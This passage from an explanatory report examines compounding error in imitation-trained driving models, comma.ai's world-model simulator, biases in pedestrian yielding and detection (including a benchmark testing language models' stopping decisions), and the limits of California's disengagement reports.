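Even a perfectly representative fleet would not prevent compounding error, in which a model's own mistakes take it into unfamiliar situations. Suppose a model trained to imitate recorded drivers steers slightly too far left on a straight road. The next camera image shows the lane from a few centimetres off centre. Good drivers spend less time there, so the model has fewer examples and is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further left, where there are even fewer examples. By the time a wheel is on the lane marking, the model may have almost no examples to imitate.

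Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Divide a drive into $T$ steps. In the situations that human drivers get into, the model takes a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and every wrong step costs 1. In the worst case the model never recovers from its first mistake, so a mistake at the first step costs $T$, one at the second step costs $T-1$, and so on. Adding these up gives a limit on the expected cost:

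$$\varepsilon T+\varepsilon(T-1)+\dots+\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon T(T+1)}{2}\le\varepsilon T^2$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the result as the smaller of $T$ and $\varepsilon T^2$, up to a constant, because a drive of $T$ steps can't have more than $T$ wrong steps.

Suppose a model makes five decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong. The last column below assumes the car never recovers from a mistake, so only the first one matters.

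| Length of drive | Steps | Expected wrong steps if the car recovers at once | Expected wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 300 | 0.03 | 4.5 |
| 2 minutes | 600 | 0.06 | 18 |
| 10 minutes | 3,000 | 0.3 | 408 |

Doubling the drive from one minute to two doubles the total error in one column and quadruples it in the other. Real driving falls in between, because cars sometimes drift back on course and human drivers sometimes wander off it.

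More recordings of good human driving would reduce the problem but not remove it. If ten times as much data cut the error rate to one in 100,000, the worst-case figure for ten minutes would fall from 408 to about 45. That is still roughly 1,500 times the figure for a car that recovers at once, a ratio no better than before. The extra recordings would mostly show cars in the middle of their lanes, so the model would still have few examples of how to return to the middle.

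A method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, addresses this. The model drives, an expert labels the situations it got into with the right action, the model trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) proved that, under certain assumptions about the learning algorithm, this produces a model with a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to.

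That can prevent an accident only if the car can recover from its mistakes. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) explains that if an expert could recover from any single mistake at a cost of at most $\mu$, the cost grows as $\mu T$ instead of $T^2$. With $\mu=10$, or two seconds to get back on course, the ten-minute drive in the example would have about 3 wrong steps instead of 408. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* showed that in the worst case, DAgger is no better than plain imitation. For example, expert advice about the next step is useless if the first mistake takes the car off a bridge.

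### Practice in a simulator

It would be dangerous and expensive to let an unfinished model make mistakes on real roads for experts to correct, so comma.ai's researchers moved the process into simulation. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulators, both of which start from users' recordings.

The older, reprojective simulator estimates how far away everything in a recorded image is, then redraws the scene from a slightly different position. It works only for shifts of up to about four metres. It treats the scene as frozen, so a neighbouring car doesn't react if the model swerves towards it, and reflections at night come out wrong. These flaws get worse the further the car strays from its recorded position, so a driving model can learn to judge its position from them, which doesn't work on a real road. To discourage this, the researchers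 added noise that limits how much information the vision network passes on.

The newer simulator is a world model, a neural network that generates the next video frame from the previous frames and the car's movement. The main version had 500 million parameters and was trained on 400,000 one-minute clips. Each simulated drive begins with two seconds of real video, with a later second of the same recording as its target. In between, the driving model controls the car and the world model generates the video its cameras would record.

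The system also needs a substitute for DAgger's expert. The world model's planner receives the final second of the recording, so it can work out a path from wherever the car has strayed to where the human driver ended up. The driving model learns to take the actions that follow this path. The researchers found that the planner did not steer the car back from a bad position without the fixed end point. They also varied how the simulated car responded, for instance by delaying the steering or adding wind, so that the driving model would cope with real vehicles.

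The researchers compared three driving models in MetaDrive, a separate hand-built simulator, and on 1,500 recorded clips kept out of training.

| Test | Plain imitation | Reprojective simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled into its lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Error in predicting the recorded driving (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

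The model trained by plain imitation was the best at predicting what the human drivers did, but it drove much worse than the others. A company that tested its models only on recordings would have picked the wrong one, even if the recordings matched its customers' roads perfectly. The comparison is also fairly good evidence that the failures came from how the model was trained rather than from whose drives comma.ai recorded, because changing the training method nearly eliminated them. The tests were few and simple, though, and covered only steering.

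comma.ai then released both simulator-trained models to users. Over about two months, a group of 500 users made 47,047 trips with the reprojective version and 40,026 with the world-model version. They had openpilot switched on for 48% of the distance with the first and 52% with the second. The researchers measured use because drivers are expected to take over from a Level 2 system from time to time. Use shows that people found both versions helpful, but not how safe they were, and the gap between them is small.

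In the same figures, openpilot's world-model version was on for 52% of the distance but only 30% of the time, so cars moved about 2.6 times as fast with it on as with it off. Like Tesla's customers, these drivers seem to prefer automation on fast roads.

### What later releases changed

In the 2025 paper, the learned model only steered. A conventional cruise control program set the speed, using radar and the detected position of the car ahead. openpilot also has an optional Experimental mode. According to *openpilot 0.9.0*, in this mode the car drives at the speed the model predicts a human would choose, and slows for bends and traffic lights.

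In training, version 0.10 replaced the hand-written planner with the world model's planner, but still took its images from the reprojective simulator. Version 0.11, which comma.ai shipped on 17 March 2026 according to the third-party summary *comma.ai openpilot*, was the first to use the world model for both the planner and the images. By then the world model had 2 billion parameters and had trained on 2.5 million minutes of video.

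The main benefit was in choosing a speed. The reprojective simulator could shift the car only a short way forwards or backwards, so it could rarely show a car speeding up or slowing down to a sensible speed. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, earlier models therefore did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on the highway. This gap came from the simulator, since users' recordings must contain many cars accelerating on highways. Testers came to prefer Experimental mode to the conventional cruise control, although volunteers may be unusually fond of new features.

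### Crashes into stopped cars

Version 0.10 also reduced a skew that comma.ai had introduced itself. One part of the model detects the car ahead, and a filter was discarding 78% of the low-speed frames that could have trained it. Engineers cut that to 52%. comma.ai says this significantly improved detection of stopped cars, especially on a slow approach, and it tested the change in 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car. If so, this is one of the clearer cases of skewed data harming a driving system, because using more of the recordings customers had already supplied reduced the fault without any new sensor.

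Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 30,000 comma.ai devices on 21 September 2026, after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles. The crashes killed three people and injured 11. The agency said openpilot might not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead. That alone does not establish that openpilot's training data contributed to the crashes.

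But the evidence so far doesn't separate the training data from other possible causes. In a fatal crash in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota hit an empty police car parked in the left lane with its warning lights on. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a third-party modification of openpilot, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). The filter change mostly concerned slow approaches, whereas this crash happened on a highway. openpilot also has a programmed limit on how hard it can brake, which better data would not change, and a car that brakes half as hard needs twice the distance to stop.

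The drivers may share the blame, since comma.ai tells them to be ready to take over at all times and warns that stationary vehicles can affect its cruise control. 汽车商业评论 notes that a device can be powered on without openpilot controlling the car. NHTSA has confirmed only that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes". Logs of whether and when the software detected each vehicle would make the causes much clearer.

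### Gaps the simulator inherits

Practice in a simulator teaches the model to handle situations that its own mistakes create, but it helps much less with situations that the fleet never recorded. Every simulated drive in comma.ai's method starts and ends with real video, so it only covers roads, weather and countries that some user drove through. If overturned trucks appeared once in every 500,000 minutes of video, 2.5 million minutes would contain five of them. The simulator could produce thousands of slightly different approaches to those five trucks, but it would have no clip of a moose to start from if no user had ever encountered one.

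The mix of scenes in the training video also carries over to the model. comma.ai trains its world model on a large body of unlabelled video, which it contrasts with training on carefully chosen rare cases from a fleet, as Tesla does with its collection triggers. An unusual scene therefore gets little weight unless comma.ai deliberately adds more clips like it.

Fixing the end of each simulated drive to match the recording may also cause trouble. Goff and colleagues show examples in which the world model turns a traffic light green to fit the later part of the recording. In another test, they moved the simulated car half a metre sideways, but the generated video showed a smaller shift. A simulator that pulls events back towards what actually happened probably understates the consequences of a mistake, particularly one that would have ended in a collision. More data and larger networks make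 the generated video more realistic, but the researchers measured this on clips from the same fleet.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, tries to fill gaps in its driving data with a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The model generates scenes that Waymo's cars rarely or never encounter, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge (Ars Technica, *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars*, 2026). *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) instead trains a model without having it imitate people. It turns driving logs into interactive simulations and trains the model in them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes rather than similarity to a human driver. The model scored higher than a replay of the human drivers on a standard planning benchmark, but its simulations were still built from recorded drives.

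Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues went further in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* and trained driving agents entirely on synthetic maps. The agents came close to the best results on several planning benchmarks without training on them. This removes the fleet's skew from the planning, but the planner still needs data about what is on the road, and a camera model trained without images of moose may not detect one.

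## Pedestrians, and the habits a model learns from drivers

comma.ai's simulator reduces compounding error, but it still treats the human driver's path as the right answer. If drivers treat some pedestrians worse than others, a model that imitates them may do the same. A model may also fail to detect some pedestrians because its training data contain too few people like them. Both problems fall on people who don't own the device and never agreed to share data with its maker.

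More recordings of children could help a detector find them, but a driving model that has learned from drivers not to stop for pedestrians needs a different remedy, because more recordings of those drivers would only reinforce the habit.

### Drivers who don't stop

*Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2014) reports an experiment at a marked crosswalk without traffic lights in Portland, Oregon. Three Black men and three white men in their twenties, matched for height and build and dressed identically, took turns stepping up to the kerb and waiting for a car to stop. In 88 usable crossings, an average of 2.02 cars drove past a Black pedestrian before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for a white pedestrian, and the average wait was 9.8 seconds for Black pedestrians and 7.4 for white ones.

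The first car to arrive stopped 56% of the time for white pedestrians and 49% of the time for Black ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap arose among later cars, perhaps because drivers who saw the car ahead carry on felt free to do the same. Each group had only three men, so part of the gap could also reflect how individual men stood or made eye contact. Oregon law did not require drivers to stop until the pedestrian stepped into the road, so the experiment measured how often drivers stopped voluntarily.

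Other field studies roughly agree, but their evidence is less clear. In *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes*, drivers at a crosswalk in a high-income area were less likely to yield to a white woman waiting at the kerb than to a Black woman. Once the women were in the road, where failing to yield is more dangerous, more cars drove through in front of the Black woman. *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors* used video from two intersections in Austin, Texas, filmed in 2024, and coded 2,767 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles by skin tone, apparent housing insecurity and other characteristics. Chandra Bhat, whose team did the work, says in the University of Texas at Austin's *Unyielding Bias* that "some lives seem to be valued less". The Austin footage resembles what a car fleet would record, but it is weaker evidence of bias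 than an experiment, because the groups may have crossed at different times or in different traffic.

Going by the Portland averages, roughly one car in two stopped for a white pedestrian and one in three for a Black pedestrian. A model that reproduced those rates would copy the bias, and one that always took the more likely action could exaggerate it by stopping for white pedestrians, if stopping were even slightly more likely than not, and driving on for Black ones. In practice the model also receives the car's speed and the pedestrian's movements, which probably predict what a driver will do much better than skin tone does. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model trained on fleet telemetry learns this difference in stopping rates.

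A representative sample would still contain the bias, as with drivers who pass cyclists too closely, and an unrepresentative one could make it worse. Goddard and colleagues cite a study in which drivers of high-status cars were less likely to yield to pedestrians, so a fleet of fairly new cars may record less yielding than occurs in ordinary traffic. Collecting data when drivers brake hard could instead overstate yielding, because it would miss drivers who don't stop at all.

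A model that faithfully copies human driving could be bad for every pedestrian. *Yield Decisions And Perceived Right Of Way At Junctions* (2026) cites an observational study in London, where only 31% of drivers turning into a side road followed the rule that gives pedestrians priority. A model that imitated them would usually fail to give way. A company can avoid this by leaving clips of drivers breaking the rule out of the training set or by programming the car to stop. Either remedy should also reduce any difference in how the car treats different groups of pedestrians.

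### Language models asked to drive

Some researchers want to use general-purpose models with broad pre-training to make driving decisions. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairYield, a benchmark that tests whether such models treat some pedestrians differently from others. The benchmark has one test for language models, which read text, and another for vision-language models, which also take images.

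For the "All Else Being Equal" test of the language models, the researchers chose street photographs in which a pedestrian near the car was about to cross, and checked the next frame to confirm that the person did. A vision-language model described each scene in at most five sentences. The researchers removed any mention of the pedestrian's gender and dropped descriptions that implied the car had to stop, which left 3,157 scenes. They then made copies of each description that differed only in an added detail about the pedestrian, such as gender, age, religion or disability, and asked each language model whether to stop.

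Photographs are harder to edit this way, so the researchers gave the vision-language models a "Self-Consistency" test on a pool of 23,812 images. They first asked each model whether the pedestrian meant to cross and whether the car had to stop for them to cross safely. If both answers were yes, they asked separately whether the car should stop and what sort of person the pedestrian was. They then compared the model's stopping decisions across the groups to which it had assigned the pedestrians.

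| Model | Test | Median stop rate across groups | Examples of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | Text | About 70% | 10% for "paralysed"; 61% for women, 92% with no gender given |
| Llama-3.1 | Text | Almost 100% | 95% for "paralysed", at least 99.6% for other disability descriptions |
| Mistral | Text | Almost 100% | 98% for women, 97% for men |
| GPT-4o | Text | Almost 100% | About half a point between some religions |
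| Qwen-3-VL | Images | 30% | 35% for women, 28% for men |
| SPHINX | Images | 15% | 20% for Black pedestrians, 10% for white |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | Images | 8% | 7% for "fair white" skin, 0% for dark skin |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Images | 1% | 50% for "Indian" pedestrians, under 4% for most other ethnicities |

The text test is a proper experiment, so the added words caused the differences. It is less clear that the models learned them from human drivers. All four language models stopped less often for "paralysed" pedestrians, but Goddard and colleagues cite a field study in which drivers yielded more often to a pedestrian carrying a cane. The models may have treated "paralysed" literally, as a sign that the person was not about to step into the road. That mistake would still be dangerous for a wheelchair user, but it wouldn't be a prejudice copied from drivers. The gap between Black and white pedestrians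 in SPHINX is also the reverse of the one in Portland.

Qwen-2.5-VL's skin-tone gap matches the human pattern, but it comes from the weaker test. A model might label a pedestrian as dark-skinned because the photograph is dark, and also be worse at deciding when to stop in dark photographs. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the scene may influence these results. The low stop rates are a bigger concern than the gaps. Even the best vision-language model failed to stop in about 70% of the cases it had just labeled as requiring a stop.

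The scoring can also hide or magnify a bias. The researchers counted only the answer to which the model gave the higher probability. If the probability it gave to stopping fell from 51% to 49%, its answer would switch from "yes" to "no", but a fall from 99% to 60% would leave the answer unchanged. GPT-4o's near-perfect scores may therefore hide larger differences in its confidence.

These general-purpose models had no extra training for driving, and most were small enough to run inside a car. They are not the systems in production cars, and they weren't trained on recordings from customers' vehicles, so skewed fleet data can't have caused the gaps. But their habits could reach a car indirectly. Sathyam and Li describe distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a large one's outputs, as a way to fit general-purpose models into limited hardware. A company that used a large model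 to label its clips could pass on that model's errors in the same way. Hiding the pedestrian's characteristics might help, since on average the models stopped more often without that information, though Mistral was an exception for gender.

### Which pedestrians the cameras miss

A detector is the part of a driving system that finds objects in images. Researchers usually report its miss rate, the share of people in the test images that it fails to find. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) found that the leading detectors of the time performed clearly worse on children. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) reported a gap by skin tone that neither low light nor obstructed views explained.

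The claim about skin tone became much better known in August 2023. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported that eight detectors were 7.5 percentage points more accurate for light-skinned people, and attributed the gap to training images with more light-skinned people. The figure came from a preprint by Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*.

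The researchers later revised the paper and retitled it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The revised skin-tone gap is a statistically insignificant 0.44 points, in favour of dark-skinned people. Almost all of the original gap had come from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. According to *Children and people with darker skin face higher street risks*, these had been 31% and 28% less likely to detect darker-skinned people, which is enough to produce an average gap of 7.3 points across eight detectors. In the revised results, both miss dark-skinned people slightly less often than light-skinned people. A reversal that large in two detectors suggests a problem with how the researchers first tested them. It also undermines the press release's explanation that the training images were imbalanced, since that imbalance would not have disappeared between drafts. Later work, including *Fairness in Autonomous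 Driving* (2024), still repeats the original finding.

The gap for children survived the revision. These are the revised miss rates, averaged over the eight detectors:

| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The images came from CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, two sets of European street scenes, and from BDD100K, a driving dataset that supplied all the skin-tone labels. The test included only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, and the ratio between the two miss rates was highest for some of the most accurate detectors. Faster R-CNN missed 5% of adults and 26% of children. At night, every detector's result for children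 is a multiple of 1/71, which implies that the sample contained only 71 children, so those figures are less certain.

Children were 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels, or 3%. If they are as rare in the training images, the detectors may have been trained on too few of them. But children are also small, and small objects are hard to detect. Li and colleagues favour this explanation, and show that both children and undetected pedestrians tend to occupy small areas of the image. A 1.2-metre child 20 metres away is as many pixels tall as a 1.8-metre adult 30 metres away. If size were the whole explanation, a car approaching at 30 mph would detect the child about three-quarters of a second later than the adult.

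They also repeated the comparison with as few as 20% of the adults and found the same gap. This doesn't show whether the training data caused the gap, because they removed adults only from the test images. A better check would compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, then retrain the detectors on more images of children and see whether the gap shrinks. Companies would need to know which pedestrians are children to do this, but driving datasets usually lack age labels and often under-represent young pedestrians, according to *LTV-YOLO* (2026).

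### Newer detectors

The best retest on newer software, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of YOLOv12, a general object detector released in 2025, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. It compared people by posture, the direction they faced and which parts of the body were hidden, but not by age or skin tone.

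In their results, the rarer group was not always the one the detectors missed more often. People with straight arms were three times as common in the test images as people with bent arms, yet the miss rate for people with straight arms was 4.9 points higher on average. People seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, were slightly more common than people seen from behind but had a miss rate 6.3 points higher. People standing with their legs together, however, were both rarer and harder to detect. These comparisons of how common each group was cover only the test images. The detectors were trained on other datasets, though those probably had a similar mix.

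Hiding a pedestrian's hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 12 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist. This is a serious problem for anyone who steps out from behind a parked car, because the car hides their legs. A low car also hides more of a child than of an adult.

Extra training on pedestrian images had mixed effects. It reduced the smaller YOLOv12 model's difficulty with hidden legs, but roughly doubled the gap between people seen from the side and from behind, from 3.7 to 7.9 points. The confidence threshold for counting a detection made a far larger difference. Before the extra training, the same model missed 6% of pedestrians when any detection counted and 62% when only detections with at least 75% confidence counted. Engineers choose this threshold, as they do the cut-off for Tesla's visibility warnings, and a high one could cause many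 misses whatever the training data.

### Evidence from robotaxis and crashes

Production systems combine many video frames, and some also use radar or lidar, so a car might still detect a person whom software misses in a single photograph. King's College London quotes Jie Zhang, who worked on both the 2023 study and FairYield, as "quite sure" that manufacturers' systems have the same biases, because manufacturers usually build on the same open-source software. The suspicion is reasonable, but a company with its own sensors and millions of its own clips could have smaller or different gaps.

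Internal documents from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, are more direct evidence. Gizmodo's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled to Detect Children* (2023), based on The Intercept's reporting, says the company knew that its cars had trouble detecting children and didn't drive more cautiously around them. The documents also described a shortage of data on children's behavior, so skewed data may have contributed. Futurism adds that Cruise could not rule out, based on simulations, that a fully autonomous car would have struck a child. No Cruise car was known to have hit a child.

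No public crash record appears to link a collision to either a detection gap or a copied yielding bias. The OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023) classified the detection findings as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm. Black and Hispanic men in the United States died as pedestrians at about twice the rate of white men between 2000 and 2010, according to federal figures that Goddard and colleagues cite. Those deaths involved human drivers. The Portland experiment measured waiting times, so it can't show how much biased yielding contributed to the deaths.

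An automated car's detector may have worked even when the car hits a child. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who stepped out from behind an SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to the company, the car detected the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. If that account is right, the questions for investigators are how early the child became visible and whether the car should have been going more slowly outside a school.

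## California's disengagement reports

Collisions like the one in Santa Monica are too rare to show which situations an automated driving system handles badly. Test drivers take over from these systems far more often, and between 2014 and 2026 California made companies report many of those disengagements. The reports give the type of road and a description of the cause, but they do not include how far the cars drove in each kind of place. This makes it very difficult to use them to check whether cars struggle in unfamiliar conditions.

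### Who had to report, and what counted

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing automated driving systems and for deploying them, for example as a taxi service. Only companies with testing permits had to file disengagement reports, once a year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, required them to report each time a car with a test driver detected a failure of its own technology, or safe operation required the driver to take over immediately. For driverless cars, companies had to report each time someone's safety required them to deactivate the system.

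For each disengagement, the company stated the type of road and who or what had started it, and described the cause in plain language. It also reported how many miles each car had driven autonomously each month. News reports usually quote miles per disengagement, which is a company's autonomous miles divided by its number of disengagements.

The definition leaves out routine takeovers, which are common. Waymo (2016) told the DMV that its cars switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, but it reported only 124 disengagements. If there were 5,000 switches, it reported about one in 40. A slightly broader view of when safety "required" a takeover could easily have doubled the published rate.

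### The final year's figures

The last annual reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when test cars drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). That is roughly twice the previous year's total, reported in the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*. In the earlier year, 20 companies with permits did no testing on public roads.

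Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives the figures for three companies. The last column shows how far chance alone could plausibly move each average. The ranges assume that disengagements happen independently, so they are too narrow if one fault caused several in a day.

| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Plausible range |
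|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 17,000 to 22,000 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 | 1,700 to 2,500 |

These figures probably cover only tests with a safety driver. The three companies' miles for 2025 add up to 4.7 million, and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports another 4.192 million miles of driverless testing. Together, the two figures make up nearly all of the state's total.

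Nuro's decline is much too large to be chance. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, takes it as evidence that Nuro's technology is not ready for the robotaxi service that Uber plans to run with it. That may be right, but Nuro was also preparing to launch in San Francisco in cars made by Lucid. A company preparing for such a launch might well move its testing to harder streets or start again with a new vehicle, and the totals don't show whether Nuro did either.

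Waymo had a similar setback in 2021, as this record of its miles per disengagement shows:

| Reporting year | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | about 5,600 |
| 2018 | about 11,000 |
| 2019 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | about 7,900 |
| 2025 | 19,234 |

*What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (Robohub, 2019) provides the figures for 2017 and 2018, and *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) provides the 2020 figure. Between 2020 and 2021, Waymo's disengagements rose from 21 to 292, far faster than its mileage. According to Techyes, Waymo blamed the introduction of a new vehicle. The rise could be due to distribution shift, since sensors mounted on a different car record the road from slightly different positions. Faulty new hardware, or test drivers who were still wary of the car, could also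 explain it.

### What the companies gave as causes

Waymo's 2016 report is unusually informative because it sorts all 124 disengagements by cause and by type of road. Of these, 112 happened on streets and 12 on highways.

| Cause | Disengagements |
|---|---|
| Software discrepancy | 51 |
| Unwanted manoeuvre by the car | 30 |
| Perception discrepancy | 20 |
| Another road user behaving recklessly | 10 |
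| Wrong prediction of what others would do | 6 |
| Construction zone | 2 |
| Emergency vehicle | 2 |
| Debris in the road | 2 |
| Weather | 1 |

The last four causes sound most like unfamiliar situations, but they account for only seven disengagements. Either the cars handled such situations well or they rarely encountered them, and Waymo did most of its testing in and around suburban Mountain View. A perception error or a wrong prediction could also come from a gap in the training data, but Waymo would have to compare the scene with that data to find out.

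Between 2015 and 2016 Waymo's disengagement rate fell by 75%, from 0.80 to 0.20 per thousand miles. Almost all of the drop was in failures that the car detected in itself, such as a broken wire or an odd sensor reading, which fell from 0.64 to 0.07. Takeovers by drivers for safety fell only from 0.16 to 0.13, a change small enough to be chance. So there was little sign that the cars' driving decisions had improved, despite the large drop in the overall rate.

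The same table for several companies would be useful, but the DMV did not require standard terms for causes, as *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) points out. One company's "software discrepancy" may be another's "planning issue", so differences between companies in such a table would mostly reflect their choice of terms.

Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the text of California's 2023 disengagement reports. The reports contained 6,584 disengagements but only 312 different descriptions, because companies reused wording. Ward used a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, to give each description a profile of ten topics. An algorithm then grouped similar profiles into eight clusters, which Ward labelled by hand. The largest cluster had 3,566 disengagements, and in 1,926 of those the car had predicted something incorrectly and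 planned a poor path as a result.

One would expect a model to make wrong predictions in unfamiliar traffic, so this is suggestive. But companies differ greatly in how many disengagements they report, so a single company that reuses a phrase could account for most of the 1,926. The clusters also seem to reflect writing style. In one cluster, "velocity", "pedal" and "pressed" each appear in 76 descriptions, which looks like a company's template rather than a type of failure.

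*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* also looked at 41 disengagements connected with crashes between 2015 and 2019. Reckless behavior by another road user caused 16 of them, or 39%, and none came from a fault in the car's perception, hardware or software. In Waymo's 2016 table, reckless road users account for only 8%. Disengagements connected with crashes may therefore be quite different from the ordinary ones that make up most of the total, although the companies described the causes in both cases. The paper also found that some disengagements in the crash reports were missing from the disengagement reports.

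### Looking for distribution shift

If unfamiliar conditions cause failures, a company's disengagement rate should rise when its cars start driving on a new type of road, in a new city or in different weather. Several studies have used the reports to compare types of road, with conflicting results. Ward describes an analysis of the reports up to November 2018 that found disengagements less likely on streets than on freeways and interstates. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) describes a logistic regression analysis that found them more likely on local roads than on expressways.

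The missing mileage probably explains much of the disagreement. Companies had to report the type of road for each disengagement, but they reported miles only by car and month. Waymo's 2016 report gives a good idea of how much this matters. It puts the "vast majority" of its 635,868 miles on surface streets, without a percentage, and the comparison depends entirely on what the percentage was:

| Assumed share of miles on streets | Street disengagements per 1,000 miles | Highway disengagements per 1,000 miles |
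|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 0.38 |

If 80% of the miles were on streets, streets look more than twice as hard as highways, but if 95% were, highways look twice as hard as streets. Either share could reasonably be called a vast majority.

The reports have the same problem with weather. A company had to mention rain if it contributed to a disengagement, but it never had to say how many miles it drove in rain. The reports can be even less informative about cities, because the list of required details did not include the city. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a category of disengagements caused by external conditions, including bad weather, crowds of pedestrians and poorly marked lanes, in which the AI "has not been trained or is overwhelmed". Skewed training data would explain why an AI had not been trained for those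 conditions, but not necessarily why it was overwhelmed. An investigator would need the company's logs to tell which happened, since the DMV's data cannot identify underlying causes, according to the same work.

The reports are better suited to studying change over time. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) includes a cleaned set of disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019, with exact dates and each car's monthly mileage. Researchers can use it to estimate how a car's disengagement rate changes as it covers more miles. Ward cites a study of the reports up to 2019 in which disengagements started by the system became less common with experience, while those started by drivers stayed frequent. A move to a new city might cause a sudden jump in one car's rate, but so could a software update or a change of driver.

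Another group tried to turn the reports up to 2022 into virtual test scenarios. According to Ward, they found the descriptions repetitive and often not detailed enough to reconstruct what had happened. If they couldn't reconstruct a scene, they could hardly have judged whether it was unusual. So the reports provide no good evidence for or against distribution shift. A company could run a much better test by using its own records to compare the same software before and after a move to a new city, with the same drivers and reporting threshold.

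### Why miles per disengagement misleads

A company's average miles per disengagement can fall even as its cars improve. Suppose a car has one disengagement every 20,000 miles in the suburbs and one every 2,000 miles downtown. With 90% of its test miles in the suburbs, it averages one every 10,500 miles. A year later, engineers have cut the rate of disengagements per mile by 30% in both places, but half of the test miles are now downtown. The car now averages one disengagement every 5,200 miles.

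Some companies deliberately test on harder roads. The Robot Report's coverage of the 2017 figures quoted one as saying that it tested where it did because "we get better faster". In 2019 Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also used suburban streets, according to Claims Journal. Cruise still averaged 12,221 miles per disengagement, close to Waymo's 13,219. Cruise may have had the better system, or it may have reported fewer of its takeovers. Each company decides for itself what counts as a disengagement, according to The Robot Report's coverage of 2023.

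A takeover also hides what the car would have done next. It might have hit a cyclist or stopped safely. According to Waymo's 2016 report, the company's engineers estimated this by replaying each takeover in a simulator that predicted how the car and everyone around it would have behaved if the driver had done nothing. They could vary the speeds and positions thousands of times. The method is sensible, but Waymo's simulator, like comma.ai's, is probably least reliable in situations that the company's cars have rarely recorded.

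Test drivers affect the rate too. Ward cites a study of reports up to 2020 in which drivers started 80% of disengagements, because they were uncomfortable with what the car was doing or didn't trust it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that the rate may therefore fall as drivers come to trust the car, even if the car hasn't changed. Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that judging a company by the rate creates an "odd incentive", because drivers who feel the pressure may hesitate to switch the system on at a difficult moment. The test fleet's miles would then be easier, as Tesla's seem to be when customers choose where to use FSD.

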